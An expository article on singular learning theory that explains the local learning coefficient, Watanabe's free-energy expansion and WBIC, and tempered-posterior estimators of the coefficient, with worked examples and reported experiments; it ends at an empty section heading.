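# The localized tempered-posterior estimator of the local learning coefficient

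## Loss volume, free energy and the learning coefficient (to 2009)

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a minimum of a statistical model's loss. It measures how fast the region of nearby parameters that do almost as well shrinks in volume as the tolerance on the loss goes to zero. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed from the late 1990s for neural networks and other models on which the usual large-sample formulas fail. Nobody can calculate it by hand for a trained network of realistic size. In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) therefore proposed estimating it by sampling parameters near the trained network from a flattened Bayesian posterior and measuring how far the loss rises on average.

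The mathematics linking an average rise in loss to a volume is older than the estimator, and most of it was in place by the time Watanabe published *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* in 2009.

### Models, losses and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w, a list of d real numbers. In a neural network, w consists of the weights and biases, and x is an input together with its target output. The data are n examples X_1, …, X_n, assumed to be independent draws from an unknown true distribution q.

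Each parameter has a population loss, the mean negative log likelihood over the true distribution, and an empirical loss, the same mean over the n examples in hand:

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w)

For a classifier that minimizes cross-entropy, L_n is the ordinary training loss. The population loss is L(w) = S + K(w), where S is the entropy of q, which does not depend on w, and K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x|w)] dx is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's. K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model at w reproduces q. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) measures K from the best distribution in the model rather than from q. This choice of reference distribution does not affect the LLC, which depends only on the loss gap L(w) − L(w*) between a parameter w and a minimum w*.

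Bayesian inference starts from a prior density φ(w) over parameters. The likelihood of the data at w is exp(−nL_n(w)), so the posterior density is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w). The integral of that product over all parameters is the marginal likelihood Z_n, and the free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. Statisticians use the free energy to compare models, since a lower value means the model as a whole made the data more probable. They can compare regions of parameter space within one model the same way. Integrating over a single region gives that region's free energy, and the region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−free energy).

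### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of the gradient of log p(x|w) with itself. It measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in w in each direction, and it is not invertible if some direction produces no first-order response.

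Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, works through a network small enough to inspect. It has one input, two hidden units and four weights, and computes

f(x) = a_1 tanh(b_1 x) + a_2 tanh(b_2 x)

with Gaussian noise on the output. Suppose that the true function is zero. Setting a_1 = a_2 = 0 reproduces it whatever b_1 and b_2 are. So does b_1 = b_2 = 0 with any output weights, and so does a pair of active units that cancel each other. Watanabe reduces the condition to two equations, a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 0 and a_1b_1³ + a_2b_2³ = 0, whose solutions form six planes in the four-dimensional weight space, all crossing at the origin. The Fisher matrix fails there too: the derivative of f with respect to b_1 is a_1 x/cosh²(b_1 x), which vanishes for every input when a_1 = 0.

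This is typical of layered models. Watanabe states in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that the Fisher matrix of a network with one hidden layer is singular exactly at those parameters whose function a network with fewer hidden units could also compute. The set of such parameters has zero volume, but it cannot be ignored because the low-loss region around them is much larger than around an ordinary point.

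### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum w* of the population loss and a small closed ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss gap is at most ε. As ε goes to 0,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ = λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks, and the more degenerate the minimum.

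Two parameters are enough to see the range. If the loss gap is w_1² + w_2², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Now let the gap be w_1²w_2⁴, which is, up to a constant factor, what results from fitting y = w_1w_2²x plus noise when the true slope is zero. The low-loss region is a cross with curved edges that hugs both axes. Inside the square where |w_1| and |w_2| are at most 1, its area is

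8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2)

and the leading exponent gives λ = 1/4, again with m = 1. Cut ε by a factor of 16 and the disc loses fifteen sixteenths of its area, while the cross loses about half.

The multiplicity m exceeds 1 when directions tie for the smallest exponent. For the gap w_1²w_2², the same calculation gives an area of 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The gaps w_1²w_2² and w_1²w_2⁴ both have a zero Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the origin, but their learning coefficients differ by a factor of two, so counting flat directions cannot determine λ.

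In a regular model the count is always the same. Near the best parameter the loss gap is approximately ½(w − w*)ᵀJ(w − w*), where J is the Hessian of L and is positive definite. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid of volume

(2πε)^(d/2) / [Γ(d/2 + 1) √det J]

where Γ is the gamma function. The curvatures in J affect only the constant, and the exponent is d/2 whatever they are. A degenerate minimum can only lie below this value. At any interior minimum of a smooth loss the gap is at most some constant C times ‖w − w*‖², so the low-loss region contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence 0 < λ ≤ d/2, an inequality that Watanabe proved together with 1 ≤ m ≤ d.

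### Resolution of singularities

Elementary integration works for a monomial such as w_1²w_2⁴, but not for a loss whose zero set consists of several surfaces that cross or touch, as in the tanh network. Those cases require the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of variables after which the zero set looks, near each point, like coordinate planes meeting at right angles.

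More exactly, there is an analytic map w = g(u) from a new space onto a neighbourhood of the minimum, one-to-one away from the zero set of the loss gap. Patches with their own coordinates, or charts, cover the new space, and in each chart

L(g(u)) − L(w*) = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

|g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|

where the k_j and h_j are non-negative integers, b(u) is positive, and |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map stretches volume. Geometers call this shape a normal crossing. The learning coefficient is then

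λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

with the minimum running over all charts and all coordinates j that have k_j > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum together in one chart.

In one variable, if the gap is u^(2k) and the volume element is u^h du, the region where the gap is at most ε extends to u = ε^(1/(2k)), so its volume is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several variables, the smallest of these exponents determines the power of ε, and ties for the smallest produce logarithmic factors.

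For w_1²w_2⁴ no map is necessary. The exponents are k = (1, 2) and h = (0, 0), so the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, and λ = 1/4 as before. The sum w_1² + w_2² needs one blow-up, the substitution w_1 = u, w_2 = uv. This turns the gap into u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian |u|, and the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The same substitution in d dimensions gives u² with Jacobian |u|^(d−1), which is how Watanabe proves that regular models have λ = d/2. For the tanh network, Watanabe finds a chart with coordinates (x, y, z, w) in which the gap behaves like x²y⁶w² and the Jacobian is |xy³w|. The ratios are 1, 2/3 and 1, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1, compared with λ = d/2 = 2 for a regular model with four parameters.

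Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold and usually compute it from the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w*))^z φ(w) dw. The largest pole of ζ is −λ, and its order is m. For the gap w_1²w_2⁴ with a constant prior on the square, ζ(z) is a multiple of 1/[(2z + 1)(4z + 1)], whose poles −1/4 and −1/2 match the two exponents in the exact area above. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) recounts the general result that V(ε) has a complete expansion whose exponents are given by the poles of the local zeta function.

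A resolution is known to exist, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) calls computing one explicitly notoriously difficult and generally impractical. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, found that the programs available at the time for resolving singularities could not handle statistical problems of the size he cared about.

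Partial answers are easier, because even an incomplete resolution yields an upper bound. For a network with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, when the true function needs only H_0 of them, Watanabe obtained

λ ≤ ½ [H_0(M + N + 1) + (H − H_0) min(M + 1, N)]

With ten inputs and one output, a hidden unit needed to represent the function adds 6 to this bound, half of its twelve parameters. A redundant unit adds only 1/2. So a large network that represents a simple function can have a coefficient far below half its parameter count, but the bound does not determine how far below for any particular trained network.

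### From volume to free energy

If the empirical loss equals the population loss L, and w_0 minimizes L, then the marginal likelihood is exp(−nL(w_0)) times the integral of exp(−n(L(w) − L(w_0))) φ(w) over parameter space. The integrand is close to φ(w) where the loss gap L(w) − L(w_0) is well below 1/n, and negligible where the gap is well above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), the prior-weighted volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum.

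A Laplace transform makes this precise. Group the parameters by their loss gap t, and let v(t) = dV/dt be the density of parameters at gap t. The integral becomes

∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, where v(t) ≈ cλ t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1)

for small t. Substitute t = s/n. The power of t contributes n^(−λ) once the factor 1/n from dt joins it, the logarithm becomes log n − log s, and for large n the log s is negligible beside log n. What remains is

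cλ Γ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

The negative logarithm of this expression is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant, so the coefficient of log n is the volume exponent λ.

Real data bring in sampling noise, since the posterior contains L_n and not L. Write nL_n(w) as nL_n(w_0) plus n times the empirical loss gap. The term nL_n(w_0) leaves the integral as a constant factor. In the empirical gap the noise is of the order of the square root of n times the true gap, and over the parameters that dominate the integral, where the true gap is around 1/n, that is a quantity of order one. It can shift the constant but not the coefficient of log n. For the average free energy Watanabe makes the argument rigorous by trapping it between two integrals without noise, one with the true gap and one with half of it, which share the same λ and m. The outcome is the free-energy expansion:

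F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1)

where O_P(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, had the law for λ and m from the same year's work. According to Watanabe, his 2009 book established the expansion for F_n itself as a random quantity, and a paper of 2010 extended it to some true distributions that the model cannot reproduce; the expansion does require conditions on q, which hold automatically when some parameter of the model reproduces q exactly.

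If the prior is positive near the optimum, its shape affects only the constant. A prior that vanishes on the degenerate set can also change λ. Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, vanishes there, and Watanabe proved that it raises λ to at least d/2.

When the model is regular, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the leading terms are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the standard approximation nL_n + (d/2) log n. In a singular model, the BIC penalty is too large. For the tanh network at n = 10,000, the penalty is about 6.1, while the BIC gives 18.4.

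The expansion also shows how loss trades off against degeneracy. Of two regions of parameter space, the one with the lower nL_n + λ log n takes most of the posterior. Suppose region A has a population loss lower by 0.001 and region B has a coefficient lower by 10. Leaving constants aside, B holds most of the posterior until n exceeds 10,000 log n, near n = 117,000, after which A does. The region with the lower loss always dominates eventually, because the loss term grows like n and the penalty only like log n, but this may require a large n. Watanabe found the same trade-off when the true function lies outside the model. In his bounds, the number of hidden units that gives the best balance is small for small n and rises with n. When two regions have equal losses, λ alone determines, to leading order, which one holds more of the posterior. Lau and colleagues warn that a lower coefficient is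 evidence of greater posterior concentration only when the losses are equal.

### Global and local coefficients

The λ in Watanabe's expansion is a global coefficient, defined using the volume of all parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. The local coefficient λ(w*) has the same definition, restricted to a small neighbourhood of one minimum w*. Lin shows that the global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient over the set of optimal parameters, because the part of the volume that shrinks most slowly as ε approaches zero eventually becomes much larger than the rest. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) likewise describes computing the global coefficient by resolving the singularity at a point P, varying P over the entire optimal set, and taking the minimum.

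The tanh network's local learning coefficient λ varies within one connected set of optimal weights. It is 1 where the output weights a_1 and a_2 are both zero and the input weights b_1 and b_2 are non-zero with different absolute values, because the loss gap there is a positive definite quadratic form in a_1 and a_2. At the origin λ = 2/3, which is also the global value.

Lau and colleagues construct a starker case, with two parameters and

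K(w) = (w_1 − 1)² (w_1² + w_2²)⁴

The optimal set is the line w_1 = 1 together with the isolated point at the origin. Near the line, the gap grows quadratically with distance from it, so λ = 1/2. Near the origin, the gap is approximately r⁸, where r is the distance from the origin, and the low-loss disc has area πε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The posterior concentrates at the origin as n grows, with odds that increase like n^(1/4), even though the line has a free direction and the origin has none.

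A local coefficient is also well defined at a local minimum that is not global, because its definition depends on the loss only through the gap L(w) − L(w*). This matters for trained networks because nobody can certify that the optimizer reached a global minimum.

### Changes of coordinates

A measure of a model's complexity would be suspect if it depended on the coordinates used to write the model. For example, a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = abx, has to learn f(x) = x, with the loss scaled so that the gap is (ab − 1)². The weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have the same LLC, 1/2, but the Hessian's trace, a common measure of sharpness, is 4 at the first and 200.02 at the second. Lau and colleagues, citing Dinh and others (2017), note that such rescalings in feedforward networks have undermined several Hessian-based complexity measures.

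The learning coefficient is invariant under smooth changes of coordinates. Let ũ = ϕ(w) be a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse that leaves the loss of every parameter unchanged. Near the minimum, its Jacobian determinant lies between two positive constants c_1 and c_2. The low-loss volume in the new coordinates therefore lies between c_1V(ε) and c_2V(ε), so the powers of ε and of the logarithm are unchanged. The Hessian is not invariant, because stretching the coordinates rescales its entries. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the result for interior points of the parameter space. Lin shows that at a boundary point the coefficient can also depend on which constraints are active.

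Invariance also simplifies calculation. Watanabe resolves the gap (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from another small network, with four charts and finds λ = 3/4. The substitution c′ = c + ab, whose Jacobian is 1, gives the same value more quickly. It turns the gap into c′² + a²b⁴, a sum of two functions of separate variables. The coefficients of such functions add, and here they are 1/2 for c′² and 1/4 for a²b⁴. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

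The inverse has to be smooth too. The map w = u³ turns the gap w² into u⁶, and measuring volume in u without the Jacobian would give λ = 1/6 instead of 1/2. Including the Jacobian 3u² gives the correct value, (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. Hironaka's resolution map likewise collapses directions on the zero set, so the formula for λ must include the Jacobian exponents h_j.

All of this concerns the limit of small ε. At any fixed ε, the volume V(ε) changes with the coordinates, and Lau and colleagues state explicitly that only the exponent is invariant.

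## Watanabe's WBIC: the free energy from one temperature (2013)

The free-energy expansion, F_n ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ log n, is hard to apply to real data because λ depends on the true distribution q, which is unknown. In a linear network with a narrow hidden layer, for example, λ changes with the rank of the true input-output map. Researchers therefore had to compute the free energy of a singular model numerically.

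Watanabe compared the available ways to estimate the free energy. Importance sampling replaces nL_n with a simpler function whose free energy has a closed form, and its accuracy depends on how closely the two functions agree. A procedure that Mathias Drton proposed in 2010 chooses a provisional true model and then looks up λ, so it works only where the coefficients have already been calculated. Sampling at many temperatures avoids both problems, but it runs a separate sampler for each of a series of distributions from the prior to the posterior, and Watanabe lists the computation required as "huge". His own proposal, the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), samples at only one temperature.

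### One rung of the ladder

The rungs are tempered posteriors. At inverse temperature β, the tempered posterior has a density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w). It is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1, and values in between flatten the posterior. Write E^β[·] for a mean under this distribution, and let

F_n(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

Then F_n(0) = 0, because the prior integrates to 1, and F_n(1) is the free energy F_n. Differentiating twice gives

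F_n′(β) = E^β[nL_n(w)]

F_n″(β) = −Var^β[nL_n(w)]

so F_n is the integral of the mean E^β[nL_n(w)] over β from 0 to 1. The ladder method approximates this integral by adding up contributions from many values of β.

The second derivative is negative unless L_n is constant, so the mean strictly decreases as β rises. F_n is the average of this mean over β from 0 to 1, and a continuous, strictly decreasing function equals its average exactly once. There is therefore a unique β* between 0 and 1 at which E^β*[nL_n(w)] = F_n, which is Watanabe's Theorem 3. In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015) describe β* as the value at which the tempered posterior has the same Kullback-Leibler divergence to the prior as to the posterior.

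Neither description helps to find β* in advance, since it depends on the data, the model and the prior. For large n, however, the free-energy expansion gives it approximately. Flattening the likelihood by β has roughly the effect of reducing the sample from n to nβ, so

F_n(β) ≈ nβL_n(w_0) + λ log(nβ)

and the derivative with respect to β is

E^β[nL_n(w)] ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ/β

This has to equal F_n ≈ nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. The loss terms cancel, λ cancels too, and what remains is β* ≈ 1/log n. The unknown coefficient drops out of the temperature although it stays in the answer. WBIC is the mean at that temperature:

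WBIC = E^β[nL_n(w)] with β = 1/log n

β is 0.145 with a thousand examples and 0.072 with a million. WBIC needs only one Markov chain. On a diabetes data set with 532 patients, Friel and colleagues found that the many-temperature method took about eleven times as long as WBIC.

### The Gamma law

The term λ/β follows from a direct calculation, which avoids the heuristic step of differentiating an approximate formula. This calculation is also the basis for estimating the LLC by sampling.

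Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0) for the population loss gap, and ignore sampling noise for the moment, so that the tempered posterior weights each parameter by exp(−nβK(w)) φ(w). In the free-energy calculation, the density of parameters at gap t was cλt^(λ−1) when m = 1. Under the tempered posterior the gap therefore has a density proportional to

t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt)

Now measure the gap in units of 1/(nβ), setting s = nβK(w). The density of s is

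s^(λ−1) e^(−s) / Γ(λ)

This is the Gamma distribution with shape λ and scale 1, whose mean and variance both equal λ. The constant c, the curvatures that determine it, the number of parameters and the temperature do not appear in it. We can therefore estimate the volume exponent without measuring any volume, by averaging nβK(w) over samples from the tempered posterior.

The Gamma law also gives the sampler's error. Each independent draw of nβK has standard deviation √λ, so the average of N draws has standard deviation √(λ/N). For λ = 1000, a single draw has a standard deviation of about 32, and averaging a hundred draws reduces it to 3.2, or 0.3 per cent of λ. For λ = 1/4, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice the mean, and half of all draws fall below 0.044. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, which is 20 per cent of λ. Successive states of a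 Markov chain are correlated, so in practice the same accuracy requires more draws.

When the multiplicity m is above 1, the mean of nβK falls slightly below λ, because the density of parameters then contains a power of log(1/t). The shortfall is about (m−1)/log(nβ), which shrinks very slowly as nβ grows. For example, the gap w_1²w_2² on a square has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000 and the mean is only 0.42.

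### Why the posterior has to be flattened

Since the Gamma law holds at any β, it may seem that the ordinary posterior would do. Sampling noise is the reason it does not. The posterior contains the empirical gap, and n times that gap is nK(w) minus noise of the form √(nK(w)) ξ_n, where ξ_n is a random function with mean zero whose size does not grow with n. Multiplying by −β and substituting s = nβK turns the exponent of the tempered posterior into

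−s + √β · √s · ξ_n

The typical values of s do not depend on β, so lowering β shrinks the noise without changing the signal. At β = 1, the noise is as large as the signal.

In a regular model the damage is exact and total. Suppose that the true distribution is realizable, the prior is flat near the optimum, and n is large enough for the empirical loss to be quadratic around its minimum ŵ. The tempered posterior is then a Gaussian centred on ŵ, and

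E^β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(ŵ) + d/(2β)

The true optimum w_0 fits the sample slightly worse than ŵ, because ŵ has adapted to the noise in these particular data. The difference nL_n(w_0) − nL_n(ŵ) is distributed as χ²_d/2, half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. Measured from the true optimum, the scaled rise in loss is therefore

β(E^β[nL_n(w)] − nL_n(w_0)) = d/2 − βχ²_d/2

The mean of χ²_d is d, so at β = 1 the right side averages d/2 − d/2 = 0, whatever the coefficient is. Draws from the ordinary posterior scatter around ŵ about as widely as ŵ scatters around w_0, so on average they fit the sample exactly as well as the true optimum does. Lowering β flattens the posterior, which widens the spread of the draws by a factor of 1/√β but leaves the distance from ŵ to w_0 unchanged. As β goes to 0, the mean of the right side approaches d/2, the correct value. At β = 1/log n, it is 86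 per cent of d/2 with a thousand examples and 93 per cent with a million.

### The theorems and the size of the error

Watanabe's main result, Theorem 4, carries this calculation over to singular models. It assumes a compact parameter space, analytic log likelihood ratios and relatively finite variance, a condition on the true distribution. For β = β_0/log n, with β_0 any positive constant,

E^β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n/β_0 + U_n √(λ log n/(2β_0)) + O_P(1)

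Here U_n is a mean-zero random variable that depends on the data and converges to a Gaussian as n grows. When the true distribution is realizable, the mean square of U_n is less than 1. Setting β_0 = 1 gives WBIC, which has the same two leading terms as F_n. By Theorem 5, WBIC for a regular model equals the ordinary BIC, nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, up to an error that vanishes as n grows, even if no parameter reproduces q.

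U_n is identically zero in some models, which Watanabe traced to what he calls the parity of the model. In the charts of the resolution that attain both λ and m, the gap is a monomial with exponents 2k_j, and the noise is proportional to the monomial with exponents k_j. If one of the coordinates that determine λ has an odd k_j, the noise changes sign as that coordinate passes through zero, and the contributions from the two sides cancel to leading order. If this happens in every such chart, the parity is odd and U_n = 0. Regular models have odd parity, since k_j = 1. The gap (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ has even parity, because the coordinate that determines λ = 3/4 has k_j = 2.

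A one-parameter example shows the effect of even parity. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean b², and the true mean is zero. The population gap is b⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. The parameters b and −b give the same distribution, so the noise has the same sign at both. If the sample mean is positive, parameters on both sides of zero fit the data better than the population gap implies, so neither side offsets the other.

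To turn the theorem into an error for λ, subtract nL_n(w_0) from WBIC and multiply by β = 1/log n. The result is

λ + U_n √(λ/(2 log n)) + O_P(1/log n)

In a realizable model, the middle term has a standard deviation below √(λ/(2 log n)). At n = 10⁶, this bound is 0.095 for λ = 1/4, or 38 per cent of the coefficient, and 6.0 for λ = 1000, or 0.6 per cent. The Gaussian with mean b² has λ = 1/4 and a standard deviation of 0.064, fairly close to its bound. This error comes from the data, so running the sampler longer does not reduce it. More data reduce it only slowly, because halving it requires quadrupling log n, for example by going from 10⁶ examples to 10²⁴.

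For large models the remainder can matter more than the fluctuation. The remainder is O_P(1), meaning it stays bounded as n grows, but the bound can increase with the number of parameters. For example, a regular model with 2000 parameters has λ = 1000 and no fluctuation term, yet its mean shortfall is βd/2, which is 72 at a million examples. The fluctuation formula gives 6.0 for the same λ.

### What λ requires of the temperature, and what F requires

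Estimating λ restricts the temperature much less than estimating F_n does. For λ, it is enough that β goes to 0, so that the noise fades, and nβ goes to infinity, so that the draws concentrate where the volume follows its limiting power law. Many schedules satisfy both conditions, including β = 1/√n. At a million examples with λ = 1/4, the fluctuation bound √(λβ/2) is 0.011 for this schedule, compared with 0.095 for β = 1/log n.

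But lowering nβ from 72,000 to 1000 also makes the sampler average over a wider region around the minimum. For the gap w_1²w_2⁴ on a square, whose coefficient is 1/4, the noise-free mean of nβK is 0.242 at nβ = 72,000 and 0.226 at nβ = 1000. A flatter posterior therefore reduces random error but increases systematic error, and the better choice depends on the model.

F_n allows no such freedom. The tempered mean contains λ/β, the free energy contains λ log n, and the two agree only if β is close to 1/log n. Watanabe's second corollary gives the leading correction:

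β* = (1/log n) (1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + …)

The ideal temperature thus varies from one sample to the next, by the same relative amount as the estimate of λ.

Confusing the two purposes can lead to selecting the wrong model. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) generated 200 points from each of two Gaussians and used WBIC to choose the number of components. With β_0 = 1, WBIC was lowest for two components, the right number, at 688.2 compared with 688.4 for three. With β_0 = 10, it was lowest for three. Theorem 4 predicts this, since β_0 = 10 cuts the complexity penalty to a tenth of its proper size, but Liu and Suzuki count it as an instability of WBIC. The same draws at β_0 = 10 could still be used to estimate λ if the estimator multiplies by the correct β.

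### Estimating λ without knowing the optimum

Watanabe wanted the free energy, and for that WBIC is complete. Extracting λ from it is harder, because nL_n(w_0) has to be subtracted and w_0 is unknown. His third corollary avoids the subtraction by using two temperatures, β_1 and β_2, both proportional to 1/log n. The unknown loss is the same at each, so it cancels from the difference:

λ̂ = (E^β_1[nL_n(w)] − E^β_2[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β_1 − 1/β_2)

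This converges to λ in probability, with an error of order 1/√(log n). *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the tempered mean mainly as a way to estimate λ, because it requires neither the true distribution nor an explicit resolution of singularities.

Watanabe tested the formula on reduced-rank regression, one of the few singular models with known coefficients. The model is y = BAx plus noise, a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units, and the true map had rank 3. He drew 100 data sets of 500 examples each, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and gave every weight a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10. For each data set and each H from 1 to 6, he ran a Metropolis sampler, which proposes small random steps and accepts or rejects them. He discarded the first 50,000 steps, then kept every hundredth state until he had 2000. He used the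 temperatures β_1 = 1/log n and β_2 = 1.5/log n, and obtained the mean at β_2 by reweighting the draws from β_1.

| Hidden units H | Half the parameter count | True λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
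| 6 | 36 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

The estimates are within 3 per cent of the theoretical values, while half the parameter count is more than twice the theoretical value at H = 6. The estimates tend to fall below theory as redundant hidden units are added. Watanabe attributes this to terms smaller than log n, including the log log n term that appears when m = 2. Multiplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate is also low at H = 5, where m = 1.

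Choosing H by the lowest WBIC gave the true rank in all 100 data sets. WBIC was thousands higher than at the true rank for networks too small to represent the truth, and 6.8, 12.2 and 16.6 higher on average for networks with one, two and three redundant units. For these last three, the leading term of the theory, the difference in λ times log 500, predicts increases of 9.3, 15.5 and 21.8.

The same experiment shows why Watanabe did not estimate λ from a single temperature, even though he knew the true optimum. At H = 3, WBIC exceeded nL_n(w_0) by 71.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Dividing by log 500 gives a coefficient of 11.4, but the true value is 13.5. The 6 × 6 matrices of rank 3 form a smooth family of dimension 27, so near the optimum this network behaves like a regular model with 27 parameters. The regular formula, (27/2) log 500 − χ²_27/2, has mean 70.4 and standard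 deviation 3.7, which explains nearly all of the shortfall. The two-temperature formula largely avoids this error because χ²_27/2 does not depend on β and cancels along with the loss.

λ can also be estimated from a variance without knowing the optimum, because subtracting a constant does not change a variance. Under the Gamma law, nβK has variance λ as well as mean λ, so Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed the estimator β² Var^β[nL_n(w)]. This estimator is the limit of the two-temperature formula as the two temperatures converge, and its fluctuation term is half that of an estimate from the mean.

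Imai tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, where λ = 3/4. Over 1000 simulations, the average estimate was 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 at both sample sizes. Averaging over 100 simulated data sets reduced the standard deviation to 0.013 but did not change the bias.

This estimator uses a sample variance, which is much noisier than a sample mean when the coefficient is large. With N independent draws from the Gamma distribution, the standard error of the sample variance is about √((2λ² + 6λ)/N), compared with √(λ/N) for the mean. At λ = 1000, the variance needs about 2000 times as many draws for the same precision.

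### WBIC is usually too low

Friel and colleagues made the first broad test of WBIC as an approximation to the free energy F_n. They found that WBIC was below F_n in four kinds of model, including a mixture of three Gaussians. They and Imai work with the log evidence, which is −F_n, so they describe this as overestimating the evidence.

One of their data sets records the strength of 42 specimens of radiata pine, and F_n has an exact formula for the two linear regressions they fitted to it. F_n was 310.13 for one regression and 301.70 for the other, while WBIC averaged 308.34 and 299.84. The temperature contributed to the gap, since the mean matched F_n at β* ≈ 0.19 and WBIC uses 1/log 42 ≈ 0.267.

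The discrepancy grew as they made the prior vaguer. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 under a zero-centred prior of variance v shows why. F_n exceeds the minimum loss nL_n(ŵ) by about ½ log(nv), which grows with v because a wider prior puts less weight near the data. WBIC exceeds it by about ½ log n whatever v is. The gap is therefore about ½ log v, which is 1.2 for v = 10 and 3.5 for v = 1000. For v = 1, a prior carrying as much information as a single observation, the gap is close to zero. It does not affect λ, and more data do not remove it, because it belongs to the constant-order part of F_n, which WBIC was not designed to match.

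There is also a bias that has nothing to do with the width of the prior. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified it by working out the constant-order term in the mean of WBIC:

E[WBIC] = E[nL_n(w_0)] + λ log n − ν(1/log n) + o(1)

The quantity ν(β) is the singular fluctuation. It is the expected value, as n grows, of β/2 times the sum over examples of the variance of log p(X_i|w) under the tempered posterior. Since ν is positive, WBIC is on average below nL_n(w_0) + λ log n. In the Gaussian-mean model ν = 1/2 at every temperature, which is the mean of half a χ²_1 variable. Imai's bias is the general form of the term that cancelled the coefficient at β = 1 in a regular model. It biases an estimate of λ measured from the true optimum downward by βν.

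The singular fluctuation can be estimated from the same draws as WBIC, and Imai used it to correct WBIC. On the pine data, the correction raised WBIC from 308.09 to 310.10 for the first regression, which is almost exactly F_n. For the second, it raised WBIC from 299.33 to 300.83, compared with an F_n of 301.70. On the two-Gaussian mixture, it removed a little over half the error at both n = 50 and n = 200.

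The correction is not expected to remove the error completely, because it restores nL_n(w_0) + λ log n, while F_n also includes a constant. That constant can even reverse the sign of the error. When Friel and colleagues reanalysed the pine data with a different, more informative prior, WBIC exceeded F_n by 3.8 for one regression and 4.6 for the other.

Later work has mostly built on the same expansion. Liu and Suzuki replace the tempered mean with the training loss of the posterior-averaged prediction plus λ log n. This removes the √(log n) fluctuation if λ is known, but not if it has to be estimated. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) uses Imai's variance estimator and the singular fluctuation to approximate WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for the loss on new data, using only draws at β = 1/log n.

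## What the theory assumes about the true distribution (2010 onwards)

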